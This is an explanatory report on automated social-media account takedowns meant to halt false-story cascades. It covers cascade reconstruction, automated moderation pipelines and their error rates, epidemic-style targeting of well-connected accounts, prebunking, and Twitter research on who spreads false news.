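# Automated account takedowns to stop harmful information cascades, and their side effects

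## What a cascade is, and how an automated takedown works

Social media users can share a post with one click, so a false story or a call to violence can reach a very large audience. The company running the platform can respond by labelling the post, showing it to fewer people or deleting it, or by acting against the accounts that spread it. An account takedown is the suspension or removal of an account, either temporarily or permanently. In an automated takedown, software chooses some or all of the accounts. The software may start from a post or account that someone already considers harmful, then find other accounts by tracing who follows whom, who reshared whom and who behaves like whom. This process is called network traversal.

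Removing a few well-placed accounts might end the spread, whereas deleting individual posts leaves the people who spread them free to post again. But a link between accounts is poor evidence of guilt, because a reporter who debunks a rumour and a critic who quotes it in disgust can both be closely linked to the propagandist who invented it.

### Two meanings of "cascade"

On social media, a cascade is the chain of reshares by which one post or story spreads from account to account. Suppose Priya posts a false claim that a polling station has closed. Tom and Lena reshare her post. Omar and Grace reshare it after seeing Tom's copy, and Felix reshares it after seeing Grace's. The record of who reshared from whom is called the cascade tree. Priya is its root, and everyone else is linked to the person whose post they saw.

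*How the cascade inference problem distorts information diffusion* (DeVerna, Pierri and colleagues, 2024) sets out a few standard measures that researchers use to describe such trees. Depth is the length of the longest chain of reshares from the original post, here three (Tom, Grace, Felix). Maximum breadth is the largest number of people at any one depth, here two. Structural virality is the average number of steps between each pair of people in the tree, here about 2.1. It would be about 1.7 if all five people had reshared directly from Priya, because everyone would then be at most two steps apart.

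A takedown is meant to stop an account from passing a claim on. If the platform suspends Tom before he reshares, Omar, Grace and Felix never see the claim through him. Suspending Lena changes nothing, and suspending Tom a day later changes very little. On a real network, the claim may still reach Grace by another route. The spread then dies out if the chance of transmission per link is below a level called the epidemic threshold.

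Economists use almost the same term, "information cascade", for something else, where people copy others and ignore what they know themselves. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) defines it as a situation in which a person's best choice does not depend on their private information. In its example, three people decide in turn whether to adopt something new, and each has a private hint about whether to adopt that is right more often than not. Ann follows her hint. Bob sees Ann's choice and makes the same one if his hint agrees with it. If his hint disagrees, the two hints cancel out and he tosses a coin. Carol sees that both adopted. Ann's hint must have supported adopting, and Bob's probably did too, so Carol adopts even if her own hint is against it.

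If hints are right 70% of the time, Carol with her bad hint should still put the chance that adopting is correct at about 57%. She therefore adopts whichever hint she gets, so the next person learns nothing about her hint from her choice and faces the same problem she did. Everyone after her adopts too. When adopting is the wrong choice, Ann and Bob will still both adopt about one time in five, and everyone after them will do the same.

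The two kinds of cascade overlap, since people sometimes share a story because others have, but they need different remedies. An economist's cascade is a failure of inference, and Bikhchandani and colleagues stress that a small amount of new information can dislodge it, which is an argument for publishing corrections. A cascade of reshares is only a record of transmission, and the people in it may believe the story, mock it or not have read it. Researchers do not always distinguish the two. For example, *Prestige bias drives the viral spread of content reposted by influencers* (2024), a study of repost chains on Twitter, credits the concept to the economists' original work. Takedowns act on transmission, so the relevant cascade is the chain of reshares.

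### The follower graph and the cascade tree

A platform also has a follower graph, the map of who follows whom. It covers every account and exists before anyone posts, whereas a cascade tree covers only the people who shared one post. The follower graph is easy to draw because the platform stores each follow, but the tree is much harder. *Modeling Morphology of Social Network Cascades* (2013) gives a small example of the basic difficulty. The same problem arises with the polling-station rumour if Grace follows both Priya and Tom and reshares it after both have posted, because either of them could be her source.

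Platforms make this worse because the data they release typically credits every reshare to the original poster, as on X (formerly Twitter), Bluesky, Mastodon and Threads. In such data, Felix appears to have reshared directly from Priya, and Tom, who did the most to spread the post, appears to have played little part. Researchers have tried to correct the trees by assuming that people reshare only from accounts they follow. That assumption has become less reliable. According to DeVerna and colleagues, half or more of X's "For You" feed now comes from accounts that the user does not follow.

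To find out how much the guesswork matters, they built a method that gives every earlier sharer a probability of being the true source:

probability = γ × (follower score) + (1 − γ) × (recency score)

The follower score is a candidate's share of the candidates' combined followers. The recency score favours whoever posted most recently, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two scores. The researchers drew hundreds of possible versions of the resharing network from 10,000 Twitter cascades around the 2022 US midterm elections and 4,710 Bluesky cascades from March 2024. They ranked accounts by the reshares each had earned and compared this ranking with the one from the platforms' own data. A correlation of 1 would mean that the reconstruction left the ranking unchanged. The correlation was between 0.45 and 0.61 on Bluesky and between 0.19 and 0.33 on Twitter. At one setting,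 fewer than one in five of the Twitter accounts in the top 5% of either ranking were also in the top 5% of the other.

This is a serious problem for takedowns. A platform that wants to remove "the most influential spreaders" will remove largely different people depending on an assumption that nobody can check, because no one has a record of the true trees. Companies have better data than outsiders, including whose reshare button each user clicked, but clicks don't establish the true tree either, because a user may see a story in one friend's post and then click the button on another's.

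### From a starting point to an appeal

An automated takedown has five steps: find a starting post or account, follow the links, score each account, act, and review the action and hear appeals. *Graph-based Features for Automatic Online Abuse Detection* (2017) distinguishes software that flags messages for a moderator from software that detects abuse and punishes users by itself. Large platforms now use both kinds, in a mix that varies from step to step.

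Traditionally, a takedown started with a person, such as a user who reported a post, a fact-checker, or an investigator who noticed a campaign. Software has taken over much of this work. In 2023, Meta's *How technology detects violations* reported that, for most categories, the company's technology found over 90% of violating content before anyone reported it. Meta partly reversed this approach in January 2025, when Mark Zuckerberg announced that for less severe violations it would wait for someone to report an issue before acting (quoted in Kayyali, 2025, *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation*).

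Software does the traversal and scoring almost everywhere, since no team of people could trace the links of millions of accounts. *Deep Entity Classification* (Xu, Goossen and colleagues, 2021) gives the most detailed public description of such a system, called DEC, which had by then run on Facebook for more than two years. DEC repeatedly scores every active account, rather than starting from one post. It uses data on the account's friends, its groups, the devices and internet addresses it has used, and then the connections of all those. Facebook's engineers call the results "deep features". One example is the average age of a user's friends. DEC computes more than 20,000 deep features per account, usually two steps out, with a sample of up to 50 neighbours for each.

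The engineers reasoned that a spammer controls their own profile but not the behaviour of the accounts around it. They left an account's own traits out of the model after an experiment in which it treated posting a link as the main sign of spam and flagged almost everyone who had posted one.

People influence DEC's scores indirectly, through its training data. Facebook first trained DEC on over 30 million accounts that cruder rules or user reports had marked, then on 240,000 accounts that human reviewers had judged. When DEC classifies an account as abusive, enforcement follows automatically, and a person reviews the decision only if the user asks. The reviewer's verdict then goes back into the training data.

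Platforms now commonly act without prior human approval. A 2023 Meta page described most of the company's removals of posts and accounts as automatic. YouTube terminated roughly 12 million channels in 2025. According to the trade site Creator Handbook, YouTube uses automated systems to identify much of the abuse and human reviewers for complex cases and appeals.

Companies most often promise human review at the appeal stage. In March 2026, Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* said that people would still make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts, even as language models took over more of the first decisions. Four months later, Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* that users could often appeal only through more AI.

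### Does any system run every step alone?

The nearest published example is Google's Scalable Cluster Termination System, which Mathur, Liu and colleagues describe in *Scalable Detection of Adversarial Synthetic Slop and Coordinated Media Abuse*. It looks for groups of video channels that flood a platform with AI-generated spam. One component uses technical signals and patterns of behaviour to group channels that seem to share an operator. A language model then judges summaries of what each channel publishes and how fast it uploads. Enforcement is automatic above a high score, and ambiguous channels go to human experts.

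Google's researchers have described the same work slightly differently in two other abstracts. In one, which has the same title, Liu, Orten and colleagues (2026) report that the system terminated 50,000 clusters containing 130,000 channels in six months on "a major Online Video Platform". That averages fewer than three channels per cluster, so these were mostly small operations. In the other, Liu, Tan and Liu (2026) write that the system was used to "triage" clusters rather than terminate them, and that 74% were routed automatically, which would leave about a quarter of the cases to people. Google has not confirmed that the platform is YouTube, as Outlook Respawn noted.

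DEC and Google's termination system are fixed pipelines, not autonomous agents in the strict sense, meaning software that chooses and carries out a series of steps towards a goal without a person approving each one. Google has also built SAFE, which is closer to an agent. *The Synthetic Gap*, by Mathur, Zhao and colleagues, describes how one AI agent in SAFE maps the links between suspicious channels, others examine the channels' behaviour and videos, and a "root agent" weighs the findings and gives a verdict on the cluster. Human analysts take over when the verdict is weak, and the design does not include removing accounts. The paper lists accuracy among its measures but publishes no figure for it.

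Some military work stops at the same point. *An Agentic Operationalization of DISARM for FIMI Investigation on Social Media* (2026) describes agents that look for foreign manipulation and sort what they find into a standard catalogue of tactics. The output goes to analysts and commanders.

There appears to be no public description of a system that starts from a harmful story, follows its cascade, removes the accounts and settles the appeals without human involvement. The parts exist separately, and Google's pipeline comes closest to combining them. But it targets spam, where the accounts exist for abuse and often share an owner, while false news spreads mostly through real people whose accounts aren't connected in this way.

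### Counting the errors

A false positive is an account that the platform acts against although it did not break the rule. A false negative is a harmful account that the platform misses. Recall is the share of harmful accounts that the detector catches, and precision is the share of flagged accounts that are harmful. Precision depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of all examined accounts that break the rule.

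Suppose a platform has 10 million accounts, of which 10,000 are harmful, a base rate of 0.1%. A detector catches 90% of the harmful accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the other 9,990,000. It therefore flags 9,000 harmful accounts and 99,900 harmless ones, so only about 8% of the 108,900 flagged accounts are harmful.

If traversal narrows the search to 100,000 accounts near a known source, and all 10,000 harmful accounts are among them, the base rate rises to 10%. Of the accounts the same detector flags, 91% are now harmful.

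| Accounts examined | Innocent accounts wrongly flagged | Harmful accounts caught | All flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000,000 | 1%, or 99,900 | 9,000 | 108,900 | 8% |
| 100,000 after traversal | 1%, or 900 | 9,000 | 9,900 | 91% |
| 100,000 after traversal, with neighbours who look alike | 10%, or 9,000 | 9,000 | 18,000 | 50% |

This is the best argument for following links, but the last row shows why the method shouldn't be trusted too far. The innocent accounts near a harmful one are not a random sample of the public. They include journalists, researchers and opponents who share the same posts, use the same words and talk to the same people. If the detector wrongly flags 10% of them instead of 1%, half of all its targets are innocent. The example also optimistically assumes that traversal finds every harmful account. If it finds only half, recall for the whole platform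 drops to 45%, however good the scoring is.

A low false positive rate in a company's own figures means little without the base rate. Liu, Tan and Liu give a rate below 0.05% for Google's system, less than a twentieth of the invented detector's. If a detector with a 0.05% rate and the same 90% recall ran on all 10 million accounts of the invented platform, it would still flag about 5,000 innocent accounts along with 9,000 harmful ones, so roughly one in three flagged accounts would be a mistake.

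Facebook's results are stronger because its engineers measured precision directly, by having people check a random sample of the accounts that DEC had classified as abusive. Precision never fell below 97% over one month. Abuse was also common on Facebook. Xu and colleagues estimate that 5.2% of active accounts would have been abusive without DEC, compared with 3.8% with it. Spreaders of one harmful story would usually be far rarer, so the same model aimed at them could be much less precise. DEC led to action against hundreds of millions of accounts, and at 98% precision, every 100 million would include 2 million errors.

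A platform that acts only on very high scores gains precision but loses recall. Google set its thresholds for automatic enforcement high enough to reach 92% to 95% precision. For one category, sexual AI-generated spam, 95% precision came with 68% recall, so nearly a third of the violating material scored too low for automatic enforcement. Zuckerberg made the same choice when he announced that Meta's filters would need "much higher confidence" before removing content.

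Companies sometimes cite a low rate of overturned decisions as proof of accuracy. Mathur and colleagues report a rate below 1% but do not explain who reviews the decisions. If the rate counts successful appeals, it is a weak measure because it misses everyone who was wrongly removed and gave up, and everyone whose appeal went to a reviewer who repeated the mistake.

### Three kinds of side effect

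The most visible harm is a false positive, the removal of a legitimate account. *FATe of Bots* (2026), on the ethics of bot detection, warns that unbalanced training data can make a detector less accurate for some languages or platforms, and that legitimate users can lose their accounts as a result. Another risk comes from scoring accounts by association. Xu and colleagues consider an attacker who sends an innocent user friend requests from a ring of abusive accounts to make the user look like part of the ring. They think this is hard to do, because DEC ignores requests the user has not accepted and one abusive friend is not enough. Still, a user can become connected to abusive accounts without being targeted. People who own several legitimate video channels have a similar worry about Google's clusters, because the software looks partly for common ownership.

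Lawful speech can also stop spreading even when every removal is correct. Someone who breaks the rules with ten posts may have written a thousand others, and a takedown usually removes those too. It also prevents the account from contributing to other cascades, including those that spread news and corrections. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) explains that moderation researchers call the removal of acceptable content over-moderation, the counterpart of leaving harmful content up. Precision does not capture this loss because it counts accounts, not the lawful speech removed with them.

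Displacement is the movement of banned users, their audience or their content to other accounts or platforms, where the harm continues. Facebook's engineers were familiar with a version of this. When Facebook blocks a method that works, attackers try variations until one succeeds or further attempts take too much effort. Before DEC, some attackers adapted to new defences within hours. The engineers saw no such adaptation to DEC during the month they examined, but their data covered only Facebook. A platform that counts harmful posts only on its own pages will record a success even if the people behind them have moved to a competitor.

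## Removing the best-connected accounts: the calculation from epidemic theory

The idea that a platform can stop a story by removing a few accounts comes from the mathematics of infectious disease. A suspended account can neither receive a story nor share it, just as a vaccinated person neither catches a disease nor passes it on. If stories spread like infections, research on whom to vaccinate first also shows which accounts to remove. Researchers call this approach targeted immunization, and it usually targets the people with the most links.

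### Why a few accounts make a network easy to infect

In the simplest model, an account that shares a story has one chance to pass it along each of its links, and never shares the story again. Newman (2002), in *The spread of epidemic disease on networks*, showed that in a very large random network the story can reach a substantial share of all accounts only if the chance per link is above this threshold:

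threshold = mean number of links ÷ (mean of the squared number of links − mean number of links)

A link followed at random is more likely to lead to an account with many links, because more links end there. Once the story reaches an account, it can leave by every link except the one it came in by. An account with k links therefore contributes k × (k − 1) to the spread, because the chance that the story reaches it is proportional to k and there are k − 1 ways out. The average of k × (k − 1) is the denominator of the formula. Dividing it by the mean number of links gives the average number of ways out at the end of a link. The story grows if it takes more than one of them on average, so the threshold is one divided by the average number of ways out.

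Because the formula squares each account's number of links, a well-connected account (a hub) counts for far more than its share of links. An account with 400 links adds 13,300 times as much to the denominator as an account with 4.

Kenah and Robins later found a mistake in Newman's argument, which they describe in *Second look at the spread of epidemics on networks*. If some people stay infectious for longer than others, his method gives the wrong probability that an epidemic starts, but it still gives the correct threshold and final size.

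Suppose a very large network is joined at random, and of every 1,000 accounts, 990 have 4 links and 10 hubs have 400. The mean number of links is 7.96 and the mean square is about 1,616, so the threshold is 7.96 ÷ (1,616 − 7.96), or about 0.5%. Hubs are 1% of accounts, but following a random link leads to one about half the time. Even if the chance of passing a story along each link is 0.5%, a hub with 400 links will pass it to two others on average.

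If the platform removes the hubs, the other accounts lose about half their links, leaving them with two on average, and the threshold rises to about 67%. If it instead removes ten accounts in every 1,000 at random, most of those accounts will have four links, and the threshold stays at about 0.5%.

Suppose a story has a 10% chance of passing along each link. With the hubs in place, a story that takes off reaches about 22% of all accounts. After the hubs are removed, a story that starts at a random account reaches an average of 1.2 accounts, including that one.

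This is a large effect for removing 1% of accounts, but the removal also destroys about three quarters of all links and leaves about 6% of the remaining accounts with none. Those links carried true messages as well as false ones, so a correction with the same 10% chance of passing along each link would die out just as fast. The formula does not include what accounts have posted, so the hubs removed may include a newspaper or a health ministry.

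Losing truthful accounts can also directly help the false story spread. In *Modeling Duelling Contagions of True and False Information* (2026), a simulation of competing true and false messages, the false ones spread much further when people who knew the truth kept quiet. In dense networks, 53% of people ended up correctly informed when the true message started with people willing to speak, compared with 38% when it started with people chosen at random.

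### Whom to remove, with and without a map

Earlier work had shown that a network with large hubs holds together when random points fail but breaks up when the hubs are removed. In 2002, the physicists Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani applied this to epidemics in *Immunization of complex networks*, simulating random and targeted immunization on two kinds of artificial network. Points in both had six links on average. In one network, all points had roughly the same number of links, while the other was scale-free, meaning that most points had few links and a small number had very many. Points could be infected repeatedly, so the formula for the epidemic threshold was slightly different (the mean number of links divided by the mean square), but the two formulas give nearly the same answer for a network with large hubs.

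In the even network, immunizing about 38% of people at random ended the infection, and choosing the best connected did no better. In the scale-free network, random immunization failed, and the share it requires approaches 100% as such a network grows. Immunizing the best-connected people ended the infection at a share of about 16%. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani found the same pattern on a map of 6,313 points on the internet, where immunizing a quarter of them at random reduced the infection by less than half.

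The 16% suggests that the worked example's 1% is too low as a general guide. The example needs so few removals because it has just two kinds of account, with very different numbers of connections. The paper's own approximate formula would have given about 7% instead of 16%, but on a platform with hundreds of millions of users, either figure is far more than "a few accounts".

Targeting hubs requires knowing who they are. *Efficient Immunization Strategies for Computer Networks and Populations* (Cohen, Havlin and ben-Avraham, 2003) proposed a method that avoids this requirement, called acquaintance immunization. A health service picks people at random, asks each to name a random acquaintance, and immunizes the acquaintance. Hubs have many acquaintances who could name them, so the method tends to find them without anyone having to count links. For the most common type of scale-free network,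 it reduced the share of people who had to be immunized from nearly 100% to about 25%. It works even better if the health service immunizes only people whom at least two others have named.

Gallos, Liljeros and colleagues (2007), in *Improving immunization strategies*, improved on this by asking people to name an acquaintance with more links than they had, or with more than a set number. They found this nearly as efficient as working from the full map.

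The worked network shows how far apart the methods are. To stop a story with a 10% chance per link, a platform would have to remove these shares of all accounts:

| Method | Share of accounts removed |
|---|---|
| At random | 95% |
| Random acquaintances of random accounts | 4% |
| Best connected first | just under 1% |

About three quarters of the accounts in the middle row are ordinary ones with 4 links, whose only misfortune is that someone named them.

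A platform can find its best-connected accounts from its own follower graph, without asking anyone for names. Acquaintance immunization is still relevant because software that starts from a suspicious account and follows links has the same bias. It will reach popular accounts far more often than their number would suggest, whether or not they had anything to do with the story. This bias helps vaccination, but in a takedown it produces false positives, so a designer has to correct for it.

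Counting links is also a crude way to find the accounts that hold a network together. Hubs often link to one another, so after removing one of them a platform may gain little from removing the next. Morone and Makse (2015), in *Influence maximization in complex networks through optimal percolation*, proposed a score called collective influence, which also looks at the accounts a few steps away:

collective influence = (own links − 1) × sum of (links − 1) over all accounts exactly ℓ steps away

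With ℓ set to 1, an account linked to 50 accounts that have 2 links each scores 49 × 50 = 2,450. An account linked to 5 accounts that have 201 links each scores 4 × 1,000 = 4,000 and ranks higher. Morone and Makse call such accounts "weak nodes". Their algorithm removes the account with the highest score, recalculates the remaining scores and repeats until the network has broken into small pieces.

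This goal is harder to achieve than raising the threshold. In the worked example, about 85% of the accounts left after removing the hubs would still be connected to one another, so a story that every recipient shared would still reach most of them.

Morone and Makse found that their method completely broke up a network of 469,013 Twitter users, while removing the same number of users by the standard rankings left 30% to 70% of the network connected. On a network of phone calls among 14 million people in Mexico, their method needed about half a million fewer immunizations than the best alternative, or roughly 35% fewer.

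Later work has made the choice of method look less important. Finding the smallest possible set of removals is NP-hard, meaning that no known method can do it quickly for every large network, so all practical methods are approximations. *NetBreaker* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) compared 30 of them on 185 networks and found that those based on machine learning did not consistently beat the best older ones. In the tests in *Network Topology Evaluation and Dismantling* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), collective influence was still among the methods that consistently performed best. But *Collective-Influence-Guided Feedback-Vertex-Set Selection for Network Dismantling* (2026) reports that seven methods, including collective influence, performed almost identically on two kinds of artificial network. On those and on two real networks, all seven did far better than random removal.

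The shape of the network matters more. Hu and colleagues found that the advantage of targeting is small where links are spread fairly evenly and grows as they are spread more unequally. One of the two real networks in the other study, drawn from the Add Health survey of American adolescents, collapsed only after the collective influence method had removed 44% of the people in it.

### Testing the assumptions

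All these results assume that whoever removes the accounts knows the network and that the network doesn't change. *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014), a review of the field, calls targeted strategies "hardly feasible in real-world situations" because nobody knows the whole network. A social media company knows more of its network than a health service does, but small errors greatly weaken the effect. If the platform in the worked example misses one hub in ten, the threshold rises to less than 5% instead of 67%, and a story with a 10% chance of spreading across each link still spreads.

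The formula also treats links as two-way, whereas following someone on X is one-way. A celebrity who has millions of followers and follows nobody can spread a harmful story widely but will rarely pick one up from others, so ranking accounts by followers alone can select the wrong ones. People follow and unfollow constantly, and Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani listed such changes among the features a realistic model would need. Real networks also contain tight clusters of friends, which random networks do not. According to Hu and colleagues, this can make the formula's result wrong by several percent, a small error compared with the others.

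Timing is a bigger problem, because vaccination works best before an outbreak and the calculations assume that the removals come first. Morone and Makse also ran a test in which 10% of people were infected at the start and the chance of transmission was 50%. Their method then did about as well as removing the best-connected people, because infection was already so widespread that the choice of targets hardly mattered. A takedown prompted by a viral story will usually come this late too. It has a better chance against the next story, if the same accounts would have spread that one as well. The case for removing hubs is therefore much stronger for repeat offenders than for people who happened to share one rumour. Research on false news on Twitter suggests that a few accounts do most of the spreading, but they may not be the ones with the most links.

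The models also assume that one exposure is enough, so that every contact has the same independent chance of passing the story on. This is true of measles but less clearly of opinions. *When Celebrities Speak* (2019), a nationwide Twitter experiment promoting vaccination in Indonesia, found that people responded more after several exposures than after one, although each further exposure added less. When people need to hear a story from several contacts, it spreads best between groups with many ties to each other. A hub linked to 400 strangers gives each of them only one exposure. *Emergent Directedness in Social Contagion* (2025) argues that the usual measures of centrality are poor guides in such cases. A platform that removed the hubs could then lose their lawful speech and slow the story less than the formula predicts.

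Researchers have also used records of real cascades to test the assumption that stories travel only along links. In *Empirical Evaluation of Link Deletion Methods for Limiting Information Diffusion*, Furukawa and Tsugawa (2026) used four datasets, including 90 widely retweeted English posts from 2018 and news of the Higgs boson's discovery in 2012. They deleted links between accounts, not the accounts themselves, and estimated who would still have received each post. Even on optimistic assumptions, they had to delete between 10% and 50% of all links to halve the total size of the cascades. Earlier studies had found link deletion effective, but they used artificial cascades.

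The main reason was that many people had shared a post before anyone they followed had done so. They must have found it elsewhere, perhaps in a list of trending topics or on another website, which cutting links doesn't prevent. Removing an account is more powerful, since a suspended user cannot share the post at all, no matter where they found it. But Furukawa and Tsugawa see significant drawbacks in removing central accounts and warn that celebrities may be among those removed. Recommendation feeds further limit what cutting links can do, because they show people posts from accounts they don't follow. In a simulation from *Simulating Strategies for Defense Against Brand-Targeted Online Disinformation* (Boots, 2026), a false claim about a company stayed partly contained within separate communities until the platform's algorithm carried it from one to another.

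Last, the calculations leave out displacement. A banned user can return under another name, which has no equivalent in vaccination. Hu and colleagues deliberately exclude network recovery from their survey, as does most of this literature. In the worked example, if one removed hub in ten returns with its 400 links, the result is the same as if the platform had missed it, and the threshold falls back below 5%. Neighbouring communities may also grow after a removal, which the model cannot show because it does not let new links form.

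Because of these problems, the theory is more useful for comparing strategies than for predicting what a takedown will achieve. It gives good reason to expect that removing hubs will reduce spread more than removing the same number of random accounts, at least where some accounts have far more connections than others, but much less reason to believe that a story will die out afterwards.

### Warning people instead of removing them

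A platform can use the same mathematics to choose which people to warn. Prebunking means preparing people for false claims before they encounter them, for example by showing them a weakened version of a misleading argument or explaining a common trick. A platform could send a general message to everyone, but more effective forms, such as games and personalised warnings, take time and attention. In *Network Prebunking Problem*, Furutani, Akiyama and colleagues (2025) asked which users a platform should warn if it can reach only a limited number.

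In the researchers' model, each user has a susceptibility, which is the chance of believing the false story when they receive it. Users who believe the story share it, and those who don't share a correction. Anyone who receives the correction before the story believes the correction, an assumption the researchers acknowledge is optimistic. A warning lowers a user's susceptibility, by half on average in their tests, and the account keeps all its links.

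They tested their selection method by warning up to 200 users in two networks built from Twitter users who had shared news stories, the larger with 75,915 nodes. The method consistently did better than warning the users with the most links, the most gullible users or those closest to the source. The users it chose tended to be both likely to receive the story and likely to believe it. There is no need to warn a well-connected user who wouldn't believe the story or a gullible user who would never receive it.

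The method's weak point is that the platform has to estimate how gullible each person is. Furutani and colleagues used people's sharing history, but most users in their data had shared only one item. Their formula gave someone who had shared one false story a susceptibility of two thirds, and someone who had shared one true story one third. When they added random errors to these estimates, the method became less effective. Such mistakes would matter far more in a takedown, because a wrongly suspended user loses the account, while an unnecessary warning takes up only a minute or two.

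Furutani and colleagues compared blocking users, prebunking, and having chosen users spread a correction. Blocking reduced the spread of the false story most. Corrections worked about as well if they started at the same time as the story, but much less well if they started even one step later. Prebunking worked better with stronger warnings, but it remained weaker than blocking because people who have been warned may still share the story, though they are less likely to. However, prebunking doesn't remove anyone's account, and it leaves every link open to true messages.

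## Who spreads false stories on Twitter, and how far they travel

The case for removing hubs depends on well-connected accounts doing most of the spreading. Most of the evidence on whether they do this with false stories comes from Twitter, which gave researchers more detailed data than Facebook or Instagram did. Nearly all of this evidence dates from before 2023, when Twitter became X.

### True and false stories compared

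The best-known comparison is *The spread of true and false news online* (Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, 2018), which covers 2006 to 2017. The researchers looked for replies that linked to any of six fact-checking websites, including Snopes and PolitiFact. They traced each reply back to the tweet it answered and collected all of that tweet's retweets. This produced about 126,000 cascades involving about 3 million people. Science News reports that there were about 2,400 separate stories. One story can have many cascades, because everyone who tweets it independently starts a new one.

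The researchers inferred the cascade trees from follower links and timing. They measured a cascade's size by the number of people who tweeted or retweeted the story, which is much smaller than the number who saw it.

True stories rarely spread to more than 1,000 people, while the top 1% of false cascades spread to between 1,000 and 100,000. True stories took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people. They never went more than 10 retweets deep, whereas the deepest false ones went past 19. False political stories spread further and faster than other false stories. A much smaller Chilean study of replies on Twitter, *A study on information disorders on social networks* (2023), also found that false content spread faster, taking two hours to reach a size that true content reached in six.

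The most striking of these figures describe rare events. DeVerna, Pierri and colleagues (2024) reused the data in *Information diffusion assumptions can distort our understanding of social network dynamics* and reported that two thirds of the 126,000 cascades had no retweets. The figure for depth comes from the top 0.01% of false cascades.

Vosoughi and colleagues found that people who spread false stories on Twitter had fewer followers than people who spread true ones, followed fewer accounts, tweeted less and had joined more recently. Large followings therefore don't explain why false stories travelled further. After controlling for such traits of the original poster, the researchers found that users were 70% more likely to retweet a false story than a true one. They suggest novelty as one reason, because false stories differed more from what users had seen in the previous 60 days, and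 replies to them expressed more surprise and disgust.

In tweets about COVID-19 from 2020 and 2021, users who spread false claims had fewer followers than those who countered them, the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute reports in *USC researchers discover fake news spreaders have less followers*. If false stories typically travel through smaller accounts, removing the most-followed accounts could reduce the spread of true stories more than false ones.

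The Twitter comparison could be biased because fact-checkers choose which stories to investigate, and may favour falsehoods that are already popular. To test for this, the researchers had three students check 13,240 cascades that no fact-checking organisation had covered. The results were nearly identical, but software had selected these rumours, so they were not a random sample of tweets either.

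Bots did not explain the difference either. False stories still spread further than true ones after the researchers removed the accounts that a detection program had labelled as bots. Putting the bots back sped up true and false stories about equally.

*The spread of low-credibility content by social bots* (2018) gives bots a larger role. In a sample of accounts that had shared articles from unreliable sources, the 6% that a detector labelled as bots posted 31% of the tweets linking to such sources. The two results are compatible, because bots can post a lot of false content without being the reason people prefer it to the truth. But if people themselves prefer false stories, removing only bots leaves the main cause of the spread in place.

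### Can software recognise a false story by its shape?

If false stories spread in longer chains than true ones, software could flag them without understanding what they say. The usual measure of this is structural virality (the average distance between two people in the tree), which Goel and colleagues set out in 2016. It separates a broadcast, in which everyone retweets one account, from a story that passes from person to person. The two extremes are a star and a chain, shown here with 100 people each, including the original poster:

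| | Star | Chain |
|---|---|---|
| Depth | 1 | 99 |
| Maximum breadth | 99 | 1 |
| Structural virality | 1.98 | 33.7 |
| Average number of retweets prevented by suspending one random retweeter in time | 1 | 50 |

Suspending the original poster before anyone sees the post stops both the chain and the star. Once the post has started to spread, a platform can still break the chain at any point, but removing one retweeter from the star prevents only that person's retweet. If false stories really did spread more like chains, their shape would make them easier to recognise and interrupt.

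Real cascades vary widely, even among true stories. *Anger makes fake news viral online* (2020), a study of the Chinese platform Weibo, describes one cascade of true news with 630 accounts and a structural virality of about 2, almost a pure star, and another with only 102 accounts and a structural virality of about 7.1. On average, false news had a higher structural virality than true news on both Weibo and Twitter.

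However, larger cascades tend to be deeper, broader and more viral whatever they are about, and false cascades were larger. In *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size*, Juul and Ugander (2021) sampled the Twitter data so that the true and false cascades had the same sizes. The differences in shape almost entirely disappeared. According to Stanford News (2021), if a true story and a false one had both reached 100 people, nobody could tell them apart by their cascades.

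The method can detect differences in shape. When Juul and Ugander applied it to cascades of videos, images, news and petitions, the four types still differed in shape when cascades of the same size were compared. They concluded that true and false news spread in much the same way, and that the main difference is that false news is more infectious.

A more infectious story produces more large cascades, but infectiousness alone does not change the mix of shapes among cascades of the same size. Suppose each person who shares a story prompts an average of R others to share it, with the exact number following a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent events. A four-person chain and a four-person star both require exactly three retweets. With R at 0.5, a new cascade has a 1.7% chance of ending as the chain and a 0.28% chance of ending as the star. With R at 0.9, the chances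 are 2.0% and 0.33%. The chain is six times as likely as the star in both cases. Juul, in *What does who-infected-who tell us about contagion?*, gives the equivalent argument for two standard models of contagion.

An agent that already knows a cascade's size therefore learns almost nothing about its truth from these measures of shape. Size is also a poor test, because a rule that flagged every large cascade would mostly flag things like jokes, sports clips and ordinary news. Most popular posts on a platform are of this kind, whereas the Twitter data contained only rumours that someone had checked. The agent has to examine what the post claims, which is much harder.

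*Mechanisms of True and False Rumor Sharing in Social Media* (2022) offers a partial counterargument. It analyses individual retweets instead of whole cascades, and finds differences between true and false rumours even after controlling for cascade size. But a real average difference over many thousands of retweets can still be too small to classify a single story as true or false. *Detecting False Rumors from Retweet Dynamics on Social Media* (2022), which tries to train a model to do this, reports an average cascade depth of 1.44 for false rumours and 1.42 for true ones on a logarithmic scale.

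The trees are also partly guesswork. DeVerna, Pierri and colleagues applied their reconstruction method to 28,062 of the same Twitter cascades. For cascades of about 100 people or more, the original tree and a rebuilt one had fewer than a fifth of their distinct links in common. Depth and structural virality also changed with the assumptions. The number of people in a cascade does not depend on the reconstruction, so the finding that false stories grow larger is more reliable than the finding that they travel deeper.

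All these comparisons also use finished cascades, but a takedown has to happen while the story is still spreading. The cascades in the detection study lasted 34 hours on average, and the median time to share a tweet was about 103 minutes. Juul lists what can be learned from a growing cascade as an open question.

### A few accounts share most of it

A platform might watch the accounts that have shared many false stories, since the shape of a cascade does not show whether its story is false. In *Fake news on Twitter during the 2016 U.S. presidential election*, Grinberg, Joseph and colleagues (2019) matched 16,442 Twitter accounts to American voter records and counted their links to fake news sites, which they defined as sites that look like news outlets but lack the editorial processes that make news reliable. About 16 accounts, or 0.1% of the group, posted 79.8% of the links, and 1% of the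 accounts received 80% of the fake news that appeared in the group's feeds.

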